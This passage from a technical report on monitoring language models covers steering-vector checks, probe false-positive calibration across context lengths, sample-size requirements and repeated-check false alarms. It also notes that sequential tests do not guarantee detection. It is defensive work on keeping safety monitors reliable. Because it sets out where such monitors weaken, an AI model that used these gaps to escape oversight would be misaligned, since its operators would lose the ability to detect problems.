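A large loss of steering effect can be detected with few runs. If steering produces the desired behaviour in 80% of replies to short inputs, comparing 23 short and 23 long inputs would detect a fall to 40% about four times out of five, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 60% equally often would take about 81 of each. When the model chooses between fixed answers, measuring log-odds should require fewer runs because every input gives a graded result.

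The sample should include unsteered runs at every length, because the behaviour may become more or less common as the context grows even without the vector. Operators should also measure output quality. In the 20-turn conversations described earlier, the standard vector kept its effect on the topic while fluency collapsed, so an operator who checked only the topic would have missed the problem.

The next table matches each measure to the question it can answer.

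| Question | Measure | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the false-positive rate changed? | Benign probe scores in each length bin | Changes that affect only harmful inputs | Long inputs known to be benign |
| Does the probe still detect the concept? | Labelled examples placed in long contexts | Problems specific to natural long documents | Many long runs of the model |
| Have the inputs or the model changed? | Whole-space distance | Small shifts along the probe's direction, and classes that swap places | Follow-up tests after harmless shifts |
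| Does the steering vector still work? | Runs with and without the vector | Side effects that nobody measures | Two runs per input, and a way to judge them |
| Why did the probe fail? | Refit probe and MCS | Errors in the threshold | Enough labelled examples to train a new probe |

### Sample size and repeated checks

At a 1% false-positive rate, only one in a hundred benign inputs crosses the threshold, so most of them provide little information about it. Suppose an alarm goes off when the measured rate is at least double or at most half its target. The table shows how often this alarm would be false if the true rate had not changed. The estimate from the mean and spread assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the short-input values are known exactly.

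| Benign inputs in the bin | Expected number flagged | False alarms from direct count | False alarms from mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 55% | 6% |
| 500 | 5 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7% | Under 0.01% |

An estimate based on the mean and spread uses every score, so it is much less noisy than a count of the few that cross the threshold. But it assumes the scores are approximately normal, which is a poor approximation for max-pooled probes. A sensible compromise is to use the estimate in bins with a few hundred inputs and confirm any alarm with a direct count on a larger sample.

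Guaranteeing a false-positive rate takes a minimum number of benign inputs. Gao gives the requirement for a threshold that, with confidence 1 − δ, keeps the rate at or below α:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, the minimum is 29 benign inputs for a false positive rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With only the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest benign score in the sample, which could be high enough to miss most harmful inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% limit, the threshold can be the fifth-highest score. The inputs must be independent, so one document padded in ten ways counts as one input.

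The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% gave rates of 18.7–20.0% on the test tasks, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Thresholds calibrated on one set of long documents could fail in the same way when deployed on another.

False alarms also add up when an operator repeats a check. If each check has a 7% chance of a false alarm, an operator who checks each of six length bins once a week should expect about 22 false alarms a year for every probe. Requiring a second alarm on a fresh sample of 1,000 inputs would reduce this to one or two, but would make the test less sensitive to moderate changes. A false-positive rate that had exactly doubled would trigger both alarms only about 28% of the time.

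A probe that checks a growing conversation at every turn accumulates false alarms, just as max pooling does. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten independent checks. An operator who wants to limit the false alarm rate per conversation should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each benign conversation.

Sequential tests are statistical tests for data that arrive over time, and they can control false alarms across repeated checks. But according to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, existing sequential tests don't guarantee that a real problem will be detected. A long run without alarms may mean only that the test has too little data, so the operator still needs to run labelled examples regularly.
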